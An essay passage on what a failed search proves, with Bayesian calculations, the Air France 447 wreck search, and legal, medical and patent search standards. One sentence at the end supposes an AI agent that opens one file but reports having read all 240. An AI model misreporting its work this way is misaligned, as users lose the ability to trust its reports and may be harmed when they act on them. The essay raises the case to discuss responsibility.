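Goldberg wrote mainly about people who investigate and report. Pedersen and Kallestrup broaden the account to include sources such as eyesight, which only have to track the facts and make evidence available. This version fits a search system better. They argue that when a source covers a subject well enough, the absence of good evidence for a claim is good evidence against it.

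The danger is in assuming that something would have been reported when it would not have been. In an essay in the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the decline had received little coverage. Goldberg thinks we can safely infer from a lack of news that the Eiffel Tower is still standing, but not that conditions in a local prison are acceptable.

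Levy adds that coverage may be good enough for the outline of a subject but not for its details. Suppose a video claims that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius, when the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. A viewer who hasn't heard of a change in scientific opinion can't dismiss the claim on that basis, because so small a change would not make the news. Levy thinks coverage still protects the broad beliefs that matter most for public policy. But a searcher often needs a detail, such as one letter in a lawsuit or one report of a side effect, and finding no mention of a detail is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

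### How much a failed search proves

Write $p$ for the probability, before the search, that a certain document exists, and $r$ for the probability that the search would find it if it does. If the search fails, the probability that the document exists is

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the historian thinks an article about a warning is as likely to exist as not, so $p$ is 0.5. In 1,000 such cases, the article would exist in 500. A search with an $r$ of 0.2 would miss it in 400 of those 500, and would also find nothing in the 500 cases where there was no article. The article therefore exists in 400 of the 900 cases where the search found nothing, or 44 percent. With an $r$ of 0.9, it exists in 50 of 550, or 9 percent.

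| Probability before the search | After failure, $r$ = 0.2 | After failure, $r$ = 0.5 | After failure, $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 47% |

If the historian has seen a diary that mentions the article, the probability $p$ that it exists might be 0.9 before the search. Even if a very good search then finds nothing, the odds are still close to even. Overestimating the search's success rate can also mislead. Suppose someone with a rare question starts at 50 percent and finds nothing. Using the engine's average success rate of 88.5 percent, they would lower the probability to 10 percent, but the correct rate for their question is 30 percent, which gives 41 percent.

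The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how harmful it can be to overestimate $r$. Search teams listened for the sound beacons on the plane's flight recorders. According to *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone and colleagues, 2014), they thoroughly covered the area where the wreck lay, but both beacons had probably failed. Welsh (2014), in a published discussion of the paper, notes that the searchers did not realize this. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) points out that working beacons would very likely have led them to the wreck. The silence was therefore strong evidence that the wreck was elsewhere only if the beacons worked.

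Suppose an area has a 30 percent chance of containing the wreck, and listening there would detect a working beacon 90 percent of the time. If searchers hear nothing and assume that the beacons work, they will lower the chance that the wreck is there to 4 percent. If they allow a 25 percent chance that both beacons have failed, the probability of detection, $r$, falls to 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675, and the chance that the wreck is there is 12 percent, three times as high.

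Stone and colleagues drew up a probability map on the assumption that both beacons had failed. In 2011, searchers started at the center of that map and soon found the wreck. Stone and colleagues estimate that not using this kind of analysis to plan the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year.

A document search can fail in the same way as listening for a dead beacon. The lawyers' search for "accident" might have found nearly every letter that used the word, but the people involved had avoided it, so running the same search again would have added nothing. A second search raises $r$ only if it could succeed where the first failed, for example by using other words or a different index.

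### What a missed document would cost

A 9 percent chance that a document exists may be low enough for one person to stop and too high for another. Write $q$ for that chance, $L$ for the loss from acting without the document, and $c$ for the cost of one more search. If the new search would find the document with probability $s$, and finding it would prevent the whole loss, the search is worthwhile when

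$$q \times s \times L > c$$

If another search costs $2,000 and would find the document half the time if it exists, and $q$ is 0.09, a lawyer who could lose a $1 million case over the document gains about $45,000 on average by searching again, before paying for the search. The historian, if writing for a local newsletter and willing to pay $100 to avoid the embarrassment of a mistake, gains less than $5. The search is worth its price when the possible loss is more than about $44,000, or about $9,000 if the first search was poor and $q$ is 0.44.

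This is close to the reasoning behind settling for good enough, except that the searcher is trying to avoid a loss rather than find a slightly better document. It also matters whether the loss can be reversed, like an error in an article that the author can correct next month, or is permanent, like the death of a patient from a drug the doctor gave.

*Testimony and Epistemic Risk* (Freedman, 2015) works out when people are justified in believing what others say by looking at cases where the belief matters to them. The lawyer and the historian can reasonably act differently because the lawyer has more to lose if the document does exist. This is true even if, as one could object, the stakes don't change the evidence and both should believe that the document probably does not exist.

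All these calculations need an estimate of $r$, which users usually have to guess. If the collection is fixed, an elusion test can replace some of the guesswork.

### What courts, medical reviewers and patent offices require

Some institutions have had to decide how much searching is enough. In US civil lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer signs the response to certify that it follows "a reasonable inquiry". The search must also be proportionate to the case, which depends on factors such as the amount of money at stake, the importance of the issues and the burden of searching. A party may leave out electronic sources that are too costly to reach if it identifies them, but a court can still order it to search them. The rules set no minimum recall. A judge can punish a lawyer for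 a careless search, but a missed document does not in itself prove carelessness. The Tenth Circuit took the same approach to searches for government records.

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, expects reviewers to search several databases and clinical trial registers, and to repeat the search within the year before publication. PRISMA 2020, a widely used reporting standard, calls for them to publish the full search strategy for every database and how many studies they removed at each stage. Other researchers can then repeat the search and look for gaps. But nobody can find the results of a trial that its sponsor never registered or published, so reviewers also have to consider how missing results might have distorted their conclusions.

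Patent offices face an especially hard version of this problem, because an invention must be new to be patented, and a single earlier publication in any country or language can show that it isn't. US examiners must search earlier patents and publications thoroughly, but they have limited time for each application. Applicants don't have to search, though they must disclose any important earlier work they know about. A patent therefore doesn't guarantee that the invention was new.

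| | What the searcher must do | What may remain unknown | If a document turns up later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil lawsuits | Make a reasonable and proportionate inquiry | Relevant documents that such an inquiry misses | The party must usually hand it over, but a court will reopen a finished case only in limited circumstances |
| Medical reviews | Search several sources and publish the method | Results that nobody registered or published | Reviewers can update the review |
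| US patents | Search earlier patents and publications (the examiner) | Earlier work that the examiner did not find | Others can use it to challenge the patent |

In 2001, the legal scholar Mark Lemley defended the patent office's limited searches as "rational ignorance". Most patents never earn much money or lead to a lawsuit, so it is cheaper to search thoroughly only when a dispute arises. But a competitor that can't afford the dispute may pay for a license or drop a product instead, and then nobody looks for any document the office missed.

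All three institutions judge how people searched because none of them can count what people missed. Their standards work partly because an opposing lawyer, another research team or a competitor can find fault with the search. An ordinary web user has no one else looking for the documents the search engine left out, and usually keeps no record of the search.

### Who answers for a document nobody saw

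In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The lead researcher had searched PubMed, a database of medical articles, and consulted textbooks, but he missed reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. PubMed's coverage at the time began in the 1960s. The federal office that oversees such research faulted both the researchers and the university's review board for not finding the earlier literature.

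Goldberg (2017) argues in *Should have known* that people should have known something if others legitimately expected them to know it, even if their evidence at the time did not put them in a position to know. This gives a reason to hold the searcher responsible. A volunteer can legitimately expect a researcher to know the published dangers of a drug. Few people would expect the same of a patient who looked the drug up online. Benton's *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had* examines how evidence a person should have had but lacked affects what they can be said to know.

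In a 2013 article that Munton discusses, Boaz Miller and Isaac Record place some of the duty on ordinary users too, arguing that beliefs based on filtered information are less justified when people fail to ask whether it is incomplete or biased. But users who ask may learn little, because companies keep much of their filtering secret.

Munton also argues against blaming users alone, because people adapt their searches to what an engine rewards. Judith Simon goes further and treats responsibility as spread across people and algorithms, which can't be understood separately. Her view describes how the omission came about, but it could leave an injured person with nobody to hold responsible.

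US law currently gives search companies wide protection over what they leave out of their results. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a group of New York writers and video makers sued Baidu for leaving out their work on democracy in China. A federal judge dismissed the case because the First Amendment protected the company's choice of what to show. The ruling makes it hard to sue a search engine over an omission, but it does not settle who is morally responsible for one.

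One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have found the gap with reasonable effort. The Johns Hopkins researcher could have checked which years PubMed covered and looked for older literature elsewhere. If a fault makes a search engine drop a safety warning from its index, the company that runs it may be the only party able to find out. If an AI agent opens only one file but reports that it read all 240, the user has less reason to check the rest, so more of the responsibility falls on the company that supplied the agent. The user still shares it when a mistake could kill someone, because the chance of a false report is then a good reason to check the log.
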